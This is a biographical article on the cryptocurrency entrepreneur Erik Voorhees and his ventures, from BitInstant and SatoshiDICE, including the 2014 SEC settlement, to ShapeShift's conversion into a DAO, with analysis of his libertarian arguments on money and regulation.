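# Erik Voorhees: a career from Bitcoin and ShapeShift to Venice.ai

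## Early Bitcoin advocacy and the separation of money and state

Erik Voorhees is an American entrepreneur who has worked on Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies since 2011 and on artificial intelligence since 2024. He is a libertarian, and his best-known cause is "the separation of money and state", the view that a government has no more business running a society's money than running its churches. His main ventures, in order, are:

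- 2011–2013: BitInstant, which moved customers' cash onto Bitcoin exchanges (marketing)
- 2012: Coinapult, which sent bitcoin by email and text message (co-founder)
- 2012–2013: SatoshiDICE, a Bitcoin betting site (co-owner), which led to a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2014
- 2014: ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange (founder)
- 2024: Venice, an AI service (founder)

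### Bitcoin, custody and identity checks

Anyone can copy a computer file, so digital money needs a record of who has already spent what. Until Bitcoin, a trusted company kept that record; Cato Unbound's *It's More Than Just Money* (2013) gives PayPal and Bank of America as examples. A person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described Bitcoin in 2008 and launched it in early 2009. Bitcoin instead uses a blockchain, a public record of every transaction, with copies on computers around the world.

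A payment starts in the payer's wallet, a program that stores a secret number called the private key. The payer uses the key to sign a message moving some bitcoin to the recipient's address, a string of letters and numbers. The wallet sends the message to other computers on the network, which pass it on. Machines called miners then compete to solve a hard computational problem. Farrell explains in *Bitcoin is Losing the Midas Touch* that the winner validates a "block" of waiting payments, which joins the shared record, and receives new bitcoins. No bank approves the payment, and no one can reverse it. There will never be more than 21 million bitcoins. About 8.5 million existed, at roughly $4.80 each, when Voorhees introduced the system to fellow libertarians in *Bitcoin* (2012).

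A bitcoin is a simple kind of token, meaning a tradable unit on a blockchain. Other tokens give their holders votes, access to a service or a claim on value. Custody means holding the private keys that control someone else's coins. People who keep their own keys don't have to trust a custodian, but they lose their money if they lose the keys. Those who leave coins with an exchange rely on it to return them. Voorhees lost money this way. He told Raskin, in *Interview with Erik Voorhees*, that he had "a non-small amount" at the Japanese exchange Mt. Gox when it collapsed, and that he had known it was a bad idea.

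People can use the Bitcoin network without giving their names, but US law requires financial intermediaries to collect customers' names and documents, a duty usually called "know your customer" or KYC. In practice, identity checks happen at the companies where people exchange dollars and bitcoins. Most of Voorhees's conflicts with regulators and rivals have been about those companies, and hardly any about the network itself.

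### From New Hampshire to BitInstant and Coinapult

Voorhees moved to New Hampshire in 2011 to join the Free State Project, an attempt to bring 20,000 libertarians to one small state where they could have an outsized influence on politics. In May a fellow member, Keith Ammon, posted an article about Bitcoin on Facebook. Voorhees thought it was stupid, but he was won over after reading two more articles. He told Raskin that he cannot program and that Nakamoto's paper made him feel "like an idiot". He relied on people he thought competent to judge the engineering, but felt able to judge for himself whether Bitcoin could work as money. He was hooked because anyone could send it anywhere at almost no cost, and nobody could stop the payment.

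That August he went to a Bitcoin conference of about fifty people in New York and met Roger Ver, an early investor. Ver put money into BitInstant a few months later and recommended Voorhees to its co-founder, Charlie Shrem, for the marketing job.

BitInstant gave customers a faster way to get dollars to Mt. Gox, then the leading exchange, where a wire transfer could take two weeks to arrive. Customers handed over cash at a bank branch or a 7-Eleven, and BitInstant credited the same sum, less a fee, to their Mt. Gox accounts from a pool of its own dollars there. The credit usually arrived within the hour, and customers then used it to buy bitcoins. In the 2012 primer, Voorhees advertised anonymous deposits of up to $500 at a time. He recalled that the company handled about $80,000 on its largest day.

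BitInstant sold access to a currency that works without banks, but it depended on banks to operate. They kept closing its accounts, and the staff kept opening "burner accounts", expecting to lose those too. Its investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss wanted the company to be what Voorhees called "overly compliant", while he and his colleagues preferred "minimally compliant". He left after the quarrel. BitInstant shut down in mid-2013 on its lawyers' advice. Police arrested Shrem in January 2014, and he later pleaded guilty to aiding an unlicensed money-transmitting business connected with Silk Road, an online drug market. Nobody accused Voorhees of wrongdoing in that case.

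Accounts of his role at Coinapult differ. *The future of Bitcoin* (Hopkins, 2013) calls him founder and CEO. PanAm Post's *Bitcoin for the Masses* (2014) names Ira Miller as CEO and says the two friends founded the company together in January 2012. Both can be right, since Voorhees was a co-founder who ran the company for a time. The April 2012 primer supports the early founding date because it already lists Coinapult among useful services. Its author note discloses his job at BitInstant and a partnership in some "top-secret" projects, but does not name them.

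Coinapult let people without internet access send bitcoin by text message. It moved its headquarters to Panama in April 2013 because Miller expected US rules to require documents that poor customers did not have. By 2014 it also offered "locks", which tied a customer's balance to gold, silver or a national currency. Miller gave the example of a shopkeeper in Buenos Aires who accepts bitcoins, holds them for a month and finds that they have lost half their value when it is time to pay suppliers. Locks solved that problem, but they relied on Coinapult holding the gold or dollars, so customers had to trust the company. Coinapult also blocked countries under US sanctions, including Iran.

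### The argument for separation

Voorhees was using his slogan within weeks of Ammon's post, in *Bitcoins and the Separation of Money and State* (1 June 2011). He set out the comparison with religion more fully in a talk at the Texas Bitcoin Conference in March 2015, reported in Bitcoin Magazine's *Erik Voorhees*. He argued that states once told people what to worship, and that societies came to see this as wrong because faith is too personal for an official to control. Money, he said, is "absolutely as fundamental to our lives as religion", and for many people more so. He concluded that a state monopoly over money is wrong for the same reason, and that people should be as free to choose a currency as to choose a church.

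But money is much less private than faith. Two neighbors can worship differently without affecting each other, but money is useful only if other people accept it, and how it is run affects everyone who earns or owes in it. Defenders of central banking therefore usually call it a public good and argue that officials need discretion to manage the system for everyone's benefit. Raskin and Epstein (2023), in *A Wall of Separation Between Money and State*, present that defense fairly before concluding that the dangers, above all runaway inflation, can easily outweigh the benefits. Voorhees draws his own reply from the Austrian school of economics, arguing that traders settled on gold and silver without any decree because those metals are scarce, durable and easy to carry, and that they would settle on something better if it appeared. This is a decent answer to the worry that people need one common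 money, but it leaves open who would lend to sound banks in a panic.

Whether the analogy works also depends on what Voorhees uses it to argue for. In Texas he asked only that governments "permit competition in money". Americans largely have that already, since they may own and spend bitcoin, and he told Raskin that the absence of a ban had been "a nice surprise". In the 2012 primer he goes much further and looks forward to a world in which every central bank is redundant, a position that requires him to show that central banks do harm.

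In his essays, Voorhees argues that whoever can create money can reduce the value of everyone else's. He calls savers' losses theft and says that creating money also lets governments pay for wars and welfare programs without openly taxing anyone. He believes a fixed supply would stop both. He concedes that nearly all economists think the money supply should grow with the economy, and that the Austrian economists who disagree are a "tiny little niche". He responds that the amount of money is arbitrary, as long as everyone can know it in advance and no group can change it.

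Bitcoin's predictable supply does not make its value predictable, because supply cannot respond when demand changes, so the price moves instead. Bitcoin fell from $31 to $2 in the months after its 2011 peak. When Hopkins raised volatility in 2013, Voorhees attributed it to a small, young market, pointed to four months in 2012 when the price had stayed near $5, and said that "stability comes with time, with maturity". For years that forecast did badly. The price went from about $1,200 in March 2017 to $19,000 that December and was below $4,000 at the end of 2018. He also predicted, correctly, that a coin would be worth thousands of dollars or nothing. The two forecasts are in tension, though, since a rise from $5 to several thousand dollars rewards people who bought bitcoin early but badly hurts anyone who owes rent in it.

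The remaining premise is that Bitcoin offers a peaceful way out of state-controlled money. Libertarians had complained about central banks for generations and had mostly lost the votes. "Instead of fighting the government, Bitcoin enables individuals to sidestep it," Voorhees wrote in 2012. Police can seize a payment company's servers and jail its owners, but no company runs Bitcoin. He admitted that a government could still close websites and forbid shops to accept bitcoins, and that exchanges "would be the first target", but he expected new sites to replace the old ones.

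Bailey gives a more careful version of this premise in *Opening statement*, asking whether you would want Bitcoin to exist if you did not know whose life you were about to lead, or whether honest people would be running the banks and courts around you. Someone can answer yes and still think the Federal Reserve does a good job, because the option is most valuable to people under bad governments. This is probably the best argument available to Voorhees, but it supports keeping Bitcoin as insurance, not ending central banking.

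A payment that no government can stop is also useful to criminals. Voorhees anticipated this objection in 2011 and answered that plastic bags help drug dealers and playing cards help gamblers, yet only a fool would ban either. He also denies that much of this illegal conduct is wrong. The 2012 primer mentions Silk Road among the uses for bitcoins. He later told Raskin that he saw no moral issue with consenting adults buying what they liked there, as long as there was no victim.

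The point about tools works well against a ban but less well against rules for companies, since governments allow cars and still require license plates. Some crimes also have victims. Voorhees wants courts to punish fraud, but a court can do less for the victim when nobody can freeze or return the money. Cato Unbound's *Plain Old Money Has Gotten Buggy* (2013) argues that most payment regulation exists to manage and reverse disputed transfers, and Bitcoin does not allow reversals. The primer's advice is to treat bitcoins like cash and not hand them to strangers.

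The evidence is mixed on whether cryptocurrency offers a way out of state-controlled money. Carlos Garcia reported in Fortune in January 2026 that Russia and Iran were increasingly using cryptocurrency to avoid sanctions, so governments do find these payments hard to stop. But the two countries relied especially on stablecoins, tokens that track an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Voorhees had also expected cryptocurrency to replace conventional finance. *From cryptocurrency to cryptofinance* (Muellerleile, 2025) instead describes an industry that had few connections with conventional finance in its first decade but was integrating with it in the United States by 2025.

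### The dispute with Sam Bankman-Fried

In October 2022 the challenge came from inside the industry, from Sam Bankman-Fried. He ran FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, which held billions of dollars of customers' money. On 19 October, with a bill to regulate the industry before Congress, he published a draft called "Possible Digital Asset Industry Standards". The contentious part concerned decentralized finance (DeFi), in which people trade and lend through blockchain programs that execute transactions automatically, with no company holding the funds.

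Bankman-Fried wanted the code to stay free. But anyone hosting a website that made it easy for ordinary Americans to trade through that code would probably have to register as something like a broker, and might have to check customers' identities. He proposed shared, real-time blacklists of suspect addresses, and wrote that everyone should respect the sanctions lists of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). He also suggested a 5% cap on the reward hackers keep for returning stolen funds.

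Voorhees replied the next day in *A Response to SBF and Principled Crypto Regulation*. He thought the draft's section on hacks was reasonable and supported prosecuting fraud. He also accepted blacklists that companies adopt by choice; ShapeShift had shared one with competitors since 2016. But he opposed mandatory blacklists, arguing that code is speech and that a law forcing developers to build a blacklist into it would violate the First Amendment. He also argued that a website that never holds customers' money is not an intermediary and should not need a broker's license. He estimated that compliance would cost six figures a year, enough to drive out the hobbyists who had started most early Bitcoin companies. CoinDesk (2022) quoted Adam Cochran, a DeFi developer, who likewise called the rules "a moat" for centralized firms.

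Voorhees was blunter about sanctions: "OFAC does not deserve respect. It deserves repeal." He allowed that a list of people almost certainly guilty of terrible crimes would be "somewhat reasonable", but objected that sanctions on Iran covered 83 million people, including the women then protesting against their government. He overstated the law when he called all business between Americans and Iranians illegal, since US rules exempt some trade, such as food and medicine. He also did not discuss what sanctions are for or what a government should use instead. He accepted that FTX had to obey the law, and ShapeShift later settled with OFAC itself.

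Bankman-Fried replied that he was only acknowledging existing law, not endorsing the sanctions regime, according to Roberts (2022) in *Sam Bankman-Fried, Erik Voorhees and the battle for crypto's soul*. Within days he revised the draft and, as the trade publication Blockworks reported, withdrew parts of it.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Daily Hodl (2022) reported Voorhees's claim that such an "opaque fraud" could never happen in DeFi, where anyone can inspect the code and the balances. The collapse plainly supports him on custody, because FTX's customers had given up their coins for a false promise. *Warren's Reactionary Crypto Policy vs. Dorsey's Decentralized Social Media Gambit* (2022) quotes testimony to Congress in which John J. Ray III, who took over the bankrupt company, described "old-fashioned embezzlement", a crime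 that requires custody of the money.

Neither the theft of deposits nor the dishonesty behind it settles the rest of the dispute, including whether the proposal about websites is sound and whether sanctions against Iran are just. DeFi customers can also lose everything without embezzlement if a thief exploits a mistake in the code, which is why the draft had a section on hacks.

In the same reply, Voorhees argued against compulsory disclosure, saying that adults can research what they buy and the market will supply the information they need. Yet he also called FTX "an inspiring achievement" and thanked Bankman-Fried for building it. He had been in the business for eleven years and knew that FTX was custodial, but three weeks before the bankruptcy he saw nothing wrong. If he could not tell, an ordinary customer doing the research he recommends had very little chance of spotting the problem.

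## SatoshiDICE and the 2014 settlement over unregistered shares

Voorhees had already run into disclosure rules as a seller of shares. In late April 2012, while he was still marketing BitInstant, he launched a betting site called SatoshiDICE, and over the next year he sold shares in it to strangers on the internet. The site appealed to players because they could check each bet for themselves, a feature that gamblers now call "provably fair", but shareholders had to rely much more on Voorhees.

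### How a bet worked

SatoshiDICE published a list of Bitcoin addresses, each with its own odds and payout. Players bet by sending bitcoins to one of the addresses and did not need an account. The chance of winning ranged from 0.0015% to 97%.

The site then drew a "lucky number" from 0 to 65,535. It combined the player's transaction ID with a secret of its own and put the result through a hash function, a calculation whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The lucky number came from the start of the output, and the player won if it was below the threshold for that address. Winnings usually arrived within 30 seconds because the site did not wait for miners to confirm the bet. Losers received one satoshi, a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin, to tell them they had lost.

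The secret protected the house. If the number had depended only on the transaction, players could have calculated it beforehand and sent only winning bets. SatoshiDICE published its secrets later, and Blockworks' *Bitcoin gambling* explains that players could then repeat the calculation to confirm the result. This check works only if the site fixed the secret before receiving the bet, because an operator who could choose it afterwards could pick one that made a large bet lose.

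One SatoshiDICE address offered a 24.4% chance of getting back four times the stake. Someone who made 1,000 one-bitcoin bets there could expect to win 244 of them and get back 976 bitcoins, a loss of 2.4%. Those odds and payouts are probably rounded, since TechSpot put the house edge at 1.9%, and the site's results fit the lower figure. Gamblers placed about 2.35 million bets between May and December 2012. Digital Trends gave the average bet as 0.76 bitcoins, then about $14, so the bets totaled roughly 1.8 million bitcoins, presumably with many of the same coins bet repeatedly. A 1.9% edge on that total is about 34,000 bitcoins, close to the profit of 33,310 that the site reported, according to Silicon UK's *BitCoin Casino Earns Over £50,000 A Month*.

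### Half of all transactions

Silicon UK also repeated the boast that within weeks of its launch SatoshiDICE had produced more transactions than all other uses of Bitcoin combined. Researchers could test this because the site advertised its addresses and the blockchain is public. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues analyzed the blockchain up to April 2013 and attributed about 60% of the network's activity to the site. In *Bitcoin: Technical Background and Data Analysis* (2014), the Federal Reserve economists Badev and Chen found that the site passed half of all transactions within weeks, as the boast claimed, and that its share was above 40% for most of its life.

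It was true only of the number of transactions, though. Each bet produced at least two transactions, one to the site and one back, and most bets were small. More than a fifth of the 4.1 million bets that Meiklejohn and colleagues counted were for exactly the minimum of 0.01 bitcoins. They did not publish SatoshiDICE's share of the value moving across the network, but all the major services they could identify, including exchanges, mining pools and gambling sites, together received between 20% and 40% of it. SatoshiDICE's own share must have been well below that.

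These measurements are also relevant to Voorhees's broader case for Bitcoin as money. Badev and Chen attributed almost all small payments before mid-2013 to SatoshiDICE and concluded that Bitcoin was "still barely used for payments for goods and services". In Bitcoin's busiest year up to then, its most frequent use was a dice game that Voorhees partly owned.

Other Bitcoin users complained that the game was crowding the network. Anyone who keeps a full copy of the blockchain has to store every bet permanently. Meiklejohn and colleagues calculated that 30,000 extra transactions a day added 14 megabytes. That is about 5 gigabytes a year, when the whole blockchain took up little more than 3 gigabytes. Some users called the site a denial-of-service attack, meaning a flood of traffic that stops a system from working. Others welcomed it as a stress test that Bitcoin would eventually have to pass.

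The complainants had a point, since a player paid a miner a fraction of a penny while everyone who kept a copy of the blockchain paid for storage. CoinDesk's *What will gambling do to the bitcoin block chain?* reported that PrimeDice, a rival, said it handled over a million bets a day and put only 1,000 to 2,000 transactions on the blockchain, for deposits and withdrawals. That spared the network, but players had to leave their coins with PrimeDice between bets. An unnamed executive at another gambling company, quoted by Cryptonewz (2013), defended keeping bets on the blockchain, saying "people immediately would accuse us of fraud" if everyone could not compare the payouts with the advertised odds.

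### The share sales and the buy-back

A security is, roughly, a tradable claim, such as a share or bond, that people buy in the hope of a financial return. US law also treats "investment contracts" as securities. These are arrangements in which people put money into a common venture and expect to profit from the work of others. Under the Securities Act of 1933, anyone who sells a security to the public must first file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing the business, its finances, its owners and its risks. An unregistered offering is a public sale without that filing or an exemption. The filing helps buyers judge the investment for themselves, since the SEC does not decide whether it is a good one.

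According to the SEC's settlement announcement (2014), Voorhees sold shares in two ventures without registering them. The first was FeedZeBirds, which promised to pay bitcoins to Twitter users who forwarded its sponsored messages. In May 2012 it sold 30,000 shares for 2,600 bitcoins, then worth around $13,000, and its promoters called the sale the "FeedZeBirds IPO". SatoshiDICE sold 13 million shares in two offerings between August 2012 and February 2013 for 50,600 bitcoins, worth about $722,659. Voorhees published prospectuses online and looked for buyers on the Bitcoin Forum and Facebook. The SatoshiDICE shares traded on MPEx, a Romanian exchange that dealt in bitcoins.

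The public owned 13 million of SatoshiDICE's 100 million shares, or 13% of the company. In July 2013 Voorhees announced that an undisclosed buyer was paying 126,315 bitcoins for the whole site. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin company acquisitions begin* valued the deal at about $11.5 million and called it the first major acquisition of a Bitcoin company. Under their contract, the public shareholders were due 0.00126315 bitcoins a share, but Voorhees arranged for them to get 0.0035.

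The table shows how this affected the public shareholders as a group. The last three dollar figures use a rate of about $83.50 per bitcoin, which is implied by the SEC's account of the buy-back.

| | Bitcoins | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| What investors paid | 50,600 | $722,659 |
| What the contract entitled them to | about 16,400 | about $1.4 million |
| What they received | 45,500 | about $3.8 million |
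| What they would have had by keeping their bitcoins | 50,600 | about $4.2 million |

Shareholders got back 10% fewer bitcoins than they had invested, but about five times as many dollars. The whole dollar gain came from the price of bitcoin, which had risen almost sixfold. Not counting dividends, they would have done better to keep their bitcoins.

According to Bitcoin Magazine's *SatoshiDice Sold for $12.4 Million*, people who bought shares in the original offering got back roughly the bitcoins they had put in, plus dividends worth 20% of the share price, so they did better than if they had simply held bitcoin. Early in 2013, the shares were trading at more than double their original price (Bitcoin Magazine, 2013). Anyone who bought then received no more than half their bitcoins in the buy-back, though they could still have made a profit in dollars.

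Voorhees told shareholders that the higher payment had "not been easy to negotiate", but that he believed it was "the right thing to do". The payment was generous, at almost three times what he owed them, though one user of the Bitcoin Forum called him "just a profit-chaser". The shareholders were in a weak position, because they had no right to about 29,000 of the 45,500 bitcoins they received, and a less scrupulous owner could have kept those.

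### The settlement and what it establishes

The SEC announced the settlement on 3 June 2014. Voorhees gave up $15,843.98, which the agency counted as his profit from the two share sales, and paid a $35,000 penalty. He neither admitted nor denied the findings. For five years he could not take part in issuing securities for virtual currency in unregistered transactions. He also lost access to Rule 506, an exemption that companies commonly use to raise money without registering.

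The SEC found that Voorhees had offered and sold shares to the public without registering them, and that no exemption applied. The total of just over $50,000 was small compared with the $11.5 million sale of the site, but the SEC did not challenge that sale or the legality of the gambling, and it did not charge him with fraud.

An unregistered offering breaks the law when the sale takes place, whatever happens to the price afterwards. The violation therefore stood even though most of the money had gone to SatoshiDICE's investors, who as a group had made a large gain in dollars. They would have lost most of their money if bitcoin had fallen by 80%. The SEC described no similar buy-back for FeedZeBirds in its announcement.

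The case established that a company cannot escape securities law by taking payment in bitcoins. It did not settle whether bitcoin is itself a security. The lawyer Steven Lofchie made this point in a comment on FindKnowDo's *SEC Charges Bitcoin Entrepreneur with Offering Unregistered Securities*, noting that the SEC's authority came from the shares.

It is hard to say whether registration would have helped the buyers. They faced the risk that US gambling law might cut off SatoshiDICE's customers, which is the kind of risk a registration statement has to explain. In May 2013 the site began blocking visitors with US internet addresses, and Bitcoin Magazine reported that the share price crashed. The block did little to stop determined players, who needed only a Bitcoin wallet and one of the site's addresses. Voorhees's buyers had a prospectus, but no regulator had reviewed it.

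Bitcoin Magazine defended the share sales because they let ordinary people anywhere buy into SatoshiDICE with as little as 0.0035 bitcoins, and let small companies raise money without handing control to a single wealthy investor. This argument is strong for FeedZeBirds, which raised only $13,000. The legal work for a registration would have cost many times that, so in practice the rule would have prevented the sale. The argument is much weaker for SatoshiDICE, which made more than $500,000 in its first eight months and could have paid for lawyers.

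In 2022, Voorhees argued that disclosure should not be compulsory because adults can do their own research. That argument would have applied to both sales, but SatoshiDICE's buyers could not have learned through research whether he would choose to pay them more than their contract required.

### Salt Lending and the five-year bar

The bar ran until June 2019, and a token sale in 2017 raised the question of whether Voorhees had complied with it. Salt Lending, a Denver company, made loans secured by cryptocurrency. It raised about $47 million in an initial coin offering (ICO), a public sale of newly created tokens.

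In November 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC had subpoenaed Salt that February. According to CoinDesk's *Erik Voorhees, Salt Lending Being Investigated by SEC, Report Says*, the SEC was asking whether Salt should have registered its token sale, how it had distributed tokens to insiders, and how it had spent the money. The Journal also reported that the SEC was examining whether the sale had breached the 2014 settlement. The newspaper found that an SEC filing and Salt's promotional material had listed Voorhees as a director, although people had thought of him as an adviser, as The Block's *SEC is investigating SALT Lending and its connection to Erik Voorhees* noted. Salt would not discuss the inquiry, and Staggs wrote in *Cutting Through The Noise*, a post on the company's website, that its policy was not to comment on regulators' questions.

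To show a breach, the SEC would have had to prove that the tokens were securities, that Salt sold them for virtual currency without registration or an exemption, and that Voorhees took part in issuing them. His title alone would not prove that he took part, since a director may have a large role in a token sale or almost none.

The SEC (2020) settled with Salt on 30 September 2020. It found that Salt's tokens were investment contracts because the company had told buyers that it would take steps to raise the tokens' price and that buyers could resell them at a profit. Salt had neither registered the sale nor qualified for an exemption. Without admitting or denying the findings, the company agreed to offer refunds, register the tokens and pay a $250,000 penalty.

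The SEC charged only the company. It did not name Voorhees in its announcement, and no public charge against him over Salt followed. The SEC decided that the tokens were unregistered securities but never said publicly whether he had helped to issue them. This was a good outcome for Voorhees, but it was not a finding that he had complied with the bar.

Registration did not give Salt's token holders lasting protection either. It required the company to publish regular reports, but Salt filed none for any period after December 2021. In September 2024 the SEC revoked the registration of all the company's securities, in *In the Matter of Salt Blockchain Inc* (2024).

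## ShapeShift: an exchange without accounts that became a DAO

Mt. Gox collapsed in early 2014 while holding its customers' coins. Voorhees, who was one of those customers, puts their loss at $400 million. In Forkast.News' *Are DAOs a new way for companies to go public?* he explained that he started ShapeShift right afterwards because he wanted an exchange whose design would protect its users without requiring them to trust the company. The simplest way to do that was never to store anyone's coins. ShapeShift opened on 1 August 2014 with no customer accounts.

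### How a trade worked

To exchange bitcoin for ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, a customer chose the two currencies on ShapeShift's website. The site quoted her a rate, and she entered the address of her own ether wallet. She then sent her bitcoins to a ShapeShift address that the site gave her. Once the Bitcoin network confirmed the payment, ShapeShift sent ether to her wallet from its own stock. The company never dealt in dollars or any other national currency. It made money by selling coins for more than it paid for them. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024), it handled up to 20,000 trades a day at its peak, in at least 79 cryptocurrencies and tokens, and advertised itself as a "vending machine".

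This made ShapeShift non-custodial. Customers held their own keys before and after a trade, so if the company had collapsed, they could have lost only the coins they were exchanging at that moment. They did have to trust the company during the trade. Yousaf, Kappos and Meiklejohn (2018) made 18 trades for *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers* and met long delays, apparently because ShapeShift was waiting for confirmations. Even so, the risk was much smaller than that of leaving savings at Mt. Gox for months.

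ShapeShift was also the counterparty to every trade. An ordinary exchange matches customers selling bitcoin with customers buying it, but ShapeShift bought the bitcoin itself and sold its own ether in return. Voorhees described this as trading "with no counterparty holding funds". ShapeShift did not hold customers' funds, but a casual listener could think that there was no counterparty. Not storing coins mattered to customers, but it did not help ShapeShift with the regulators who later pursued it, because they were concerned with whom it traded with and what it sold.

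### The cost of identity checks

In September 2018 ShapeShift announced that customers would have to open accounts and prove their identity, and the rule took effect in October. Voorhees said the company believed it had no choice because it was the counterparty. He called the checks "financial surveillance of innocent people" and told CoinDesk (2021) that they had driven away 95% of his users. The firms that verified identities earned more from each customer than ShapeShift did, and ShapeShift began to lose money on the customers who stayed.

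Yousaf and colleagues were collecting data on ShapeShift's trades at the time. In the month before the checks, customers made an average of 316 trades a day into Monero, a currency designed to hide who is paying whom. The average fell 80%, to 62, in the month after. Trades into Zcash, which also has privacy features, fell from 69 a day to 43. Trading in Monero and Dash, another currency with privacy features, fell most, so the customers who most wanted anonymity seem to have left first. Trading in other currencies fell less, which suggests that Voorhees's 95% covers a longer period or counts people rather than trades.

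### The laundering dispute

On 28 September 2018, before the checks took effect, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into money laundering through cryptocurrency exchanges. Its reporters followed funds from more than 2,500 suspected frauds, hacks, blackmail schemes and other crimes. They traced about $90 million to 46 exchanges, according to The Block's *WSJ investigates ShapeShift's role in cryptocurrency money laundering*. About $9 million of that went through ShapeShift, more than through any other exchange based in the United States. Wikipedia has wrongly attributed the full $90 million to ShapeShift.

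Voorhees replied that the company had worked with the journalists for five months "under false pretenses" and asked the newspaper to retract the article, saying its method was flawed. In 2019 CipherBlade, a blockchain analysis firm, repeated the investigation at ShapeShift's request and arrived at just under $3 million, according to CoinDesk's *WSJ's ShapeShift Exposé Overstated Money Laundering by $6 Million, Analysis Says*.

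The two totals differ mainly because the Journal and CipherBlade counted mixed wallets differently. If a wallet held ten ether, four of them stolen, and its owner exchanged all ten at ShapeShift, the Journal's method would count ten and CipherBlade's would count four. CipherBlade's method is better for measuring how much stolen money passed through. But if the owner was the thief, the other six were suspect too, and nobody could tell who the owner was. Pawel Kuskowski, who ran the analysis firm Coinfirm, made this objection to CoinDesk: "If you don't know the underlying clients, how do you know?" He thought the right answer lay somewhere between the two methods.

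CipherBlade was also an odd choice of reviewer. It said that ShapeShift had not paid for the work. Gerard, in *ShapeShift and CipherBlade*, pointed out that the firm was eight months old and that a Marshall Islands company owned its British one, and he wondered why ShapeShift had not hired a better-known analyst. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong. A bigger problem is that ShapeShift itself supplied the figure for part of the count, about 40 bitcoins.

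By either estimate, the sum was a small part of ShapeShift's business. Voorhees said the exchange had processed $30.3 million a month in 2017, so $9 million was about nine days' trading. But both estimates are based on the crimes on the Journal's list, so they leave out any that the reporters did not know about.

The study by Yousaf and colleagues is more useful, because the researchers were independent of both sides and looked at ShapeShift's trades in general. ShapeShift published a list of its 50 latest trades, with their currencies, amounts and times. The researchers downloaded it every five seconds from November 2017 to December 2018 and collected 2,843,238 trades. For the eight most popular currencies, they searched each blockchain for a payment of exactly the right amount at about the right time. ShapeShift's website also showed the details of any trade to anyone who entered its deposit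 address, so the researchers could confirm each match and see where the company had sent the new coins. They found both halves of a trade about 82% of the time on average, and linked 1,383,666 trades from one blockchain to another.

Voorhees had argued that blockchains are so transparent that criminals gain little from an exchange like his, and these results largely support him. In 419 of the 772 cases in which someone appeared to move money into Zcash and straight back out, the user carelessly used the same Zcash address both times, which made the money easy to trace. However, the method depended on ShapeShift publishing its trades, and it identified addresses rather than the people behind them.

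It also worked much less well once the money reached Monero. In January 2018 an investment firm called Starscape Capital raised more than 2,000 ether, then worth $2.2 million, and vanished. Yousaf and colleagues found that its wallet exchanged about 466 ether for Monero at ShapeShift in 103 trades on a single day. News reports put the amount at $517,000, more than a sixth of CipherBlade's total for all the crimes it examined. The researchers found no further trace of the money. They also found that 194 of 1,973 Ethereum addresses linked to scams in a public database had sent money to ShapeShift. The owners exchanged 1,797 ether, three-quarters of it for bitcoin and about a fifth for Monero.

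Criminals therefore did use ShapeShift, but on a fairly small scale, and it was a poor choice for those who did not know what they were doing. Gerard, a critic, accepts that the company blocked criminals it caught and reported them to the authorities, as it did with the hackers behind the WannaCry ransomware.

### The end of the company

In January 2021 ShapeShift stopped trading with its customers. Its website became an interface to DeFi exchanges, where customers traded with their own keys. The company also dropped its identity checks. Voorhees told Forkast.News that the company was "no longer involved in their transaction at any step", and that financial regulations therefore did not apply to it.

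On 14 July he announced that the company itself, which had 65 employees, would close. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) would take over the software and the brand. A DAO has no conventional board, and the people who hold its token vote on its decisions. ShapeShift's DAO would use FOX, a token the company had issued in 2019 to give customers free trading. ShapeShift gave away 340 million FOX in an airdrop, a free distribution to many people. More than 1.1 million blockchain addresses qualified, most of them belonging to past customers and the rest to users of other DeFi services. Someone who had made one to four trades could claim 200 FOX, and someone who had made a hundred or more could claim 8,500.

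ShapeShift (2021) divided the total supply as follows:

| Recipient | FOX (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Past customers and DeFi users (the airdrop) | 340 | 34% |
| Employees and shareholders | 320 | 32% |
| The DAO's treasury | 242 | 24.2% |
| A foundation to manage the transition | 75 | 7.5% |
| The company, for use while it closed | 13 | 1.3% |
| Already in circulation | about 10 | 1% |

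Each FOX carries one vote. Under the original rules, anyone with 100 FOX could make a proposal, voting lasted at least 72 hours, and a vote was valid only if holders of 4 million FOX took part. If a proposal to spend money passed, the treasury could pay it out automatically, although at first a group of employees could block thefts.

Voorhees owned about a third of the company and planned to hold only 5% of FOX. He said the project "wouldn't really be very decentralized" if he kept his third. He accepted that a rich investor might one day buy a majority of the tokens and take control, saying "that's the rules of the game".

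CoinDesk asked him whether all this was a stylish way of going bankrupt. He answered that insiders would receive their tokens gradually over three years, so they would gain only if the DAO lasted. That was a fair answer at the time. The insiders received their last tokens in June 2024, and the DAO was still running two years later. But FOX fell 96%, from $0.28 just before the announcement to about $0.012 in January 2026.

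### How decentralized is the DAO?

On the day of the airdrop, ShapeShift (2021) announced that hundreds of thousands of people now owned and controlled the majority of FOX, but by its own figures, the airdrop and the tokens already in circulation came to only 35% of the supply. They were a majority only of the tokens that holders could immediately sell or vote with, and only if every recipient claimed their share. Many probably did not. Unclaimed tokens went to the treasury, which grew from 242 million FOX to 567 million, according to ShapeShift's *FoxPower*.

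Small holders also lost the power to make proposals. After several fraudulent proposals tried to trick voters into giving up their coins, the ShapeShift DAO raised the requirement for making one from 100 FOX to at least 50,000. That is far more than anyone received for trading on ShapeShift, though it would cost only about $600 at January 2026 prices.

The 2026 votes are a better test of whether token holders have power. In January, ShapeShift DAO's *SCP 205* warned that the organization was spending $232,000 a month while earning about $30,000, and had enough cash for seven or eight months. It proposed closing the marketing and operations teams and cutting spending by 44%. Voters rejected it by 57% to 43%. A week later they also rejected a harsher plan, ShapeShift DAO's *[SCP-206] No USDC for future DAO labor related contributions*, which would have paid all workers in FOX. A company's managers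 could have imposed either plan, so token holders do have power.

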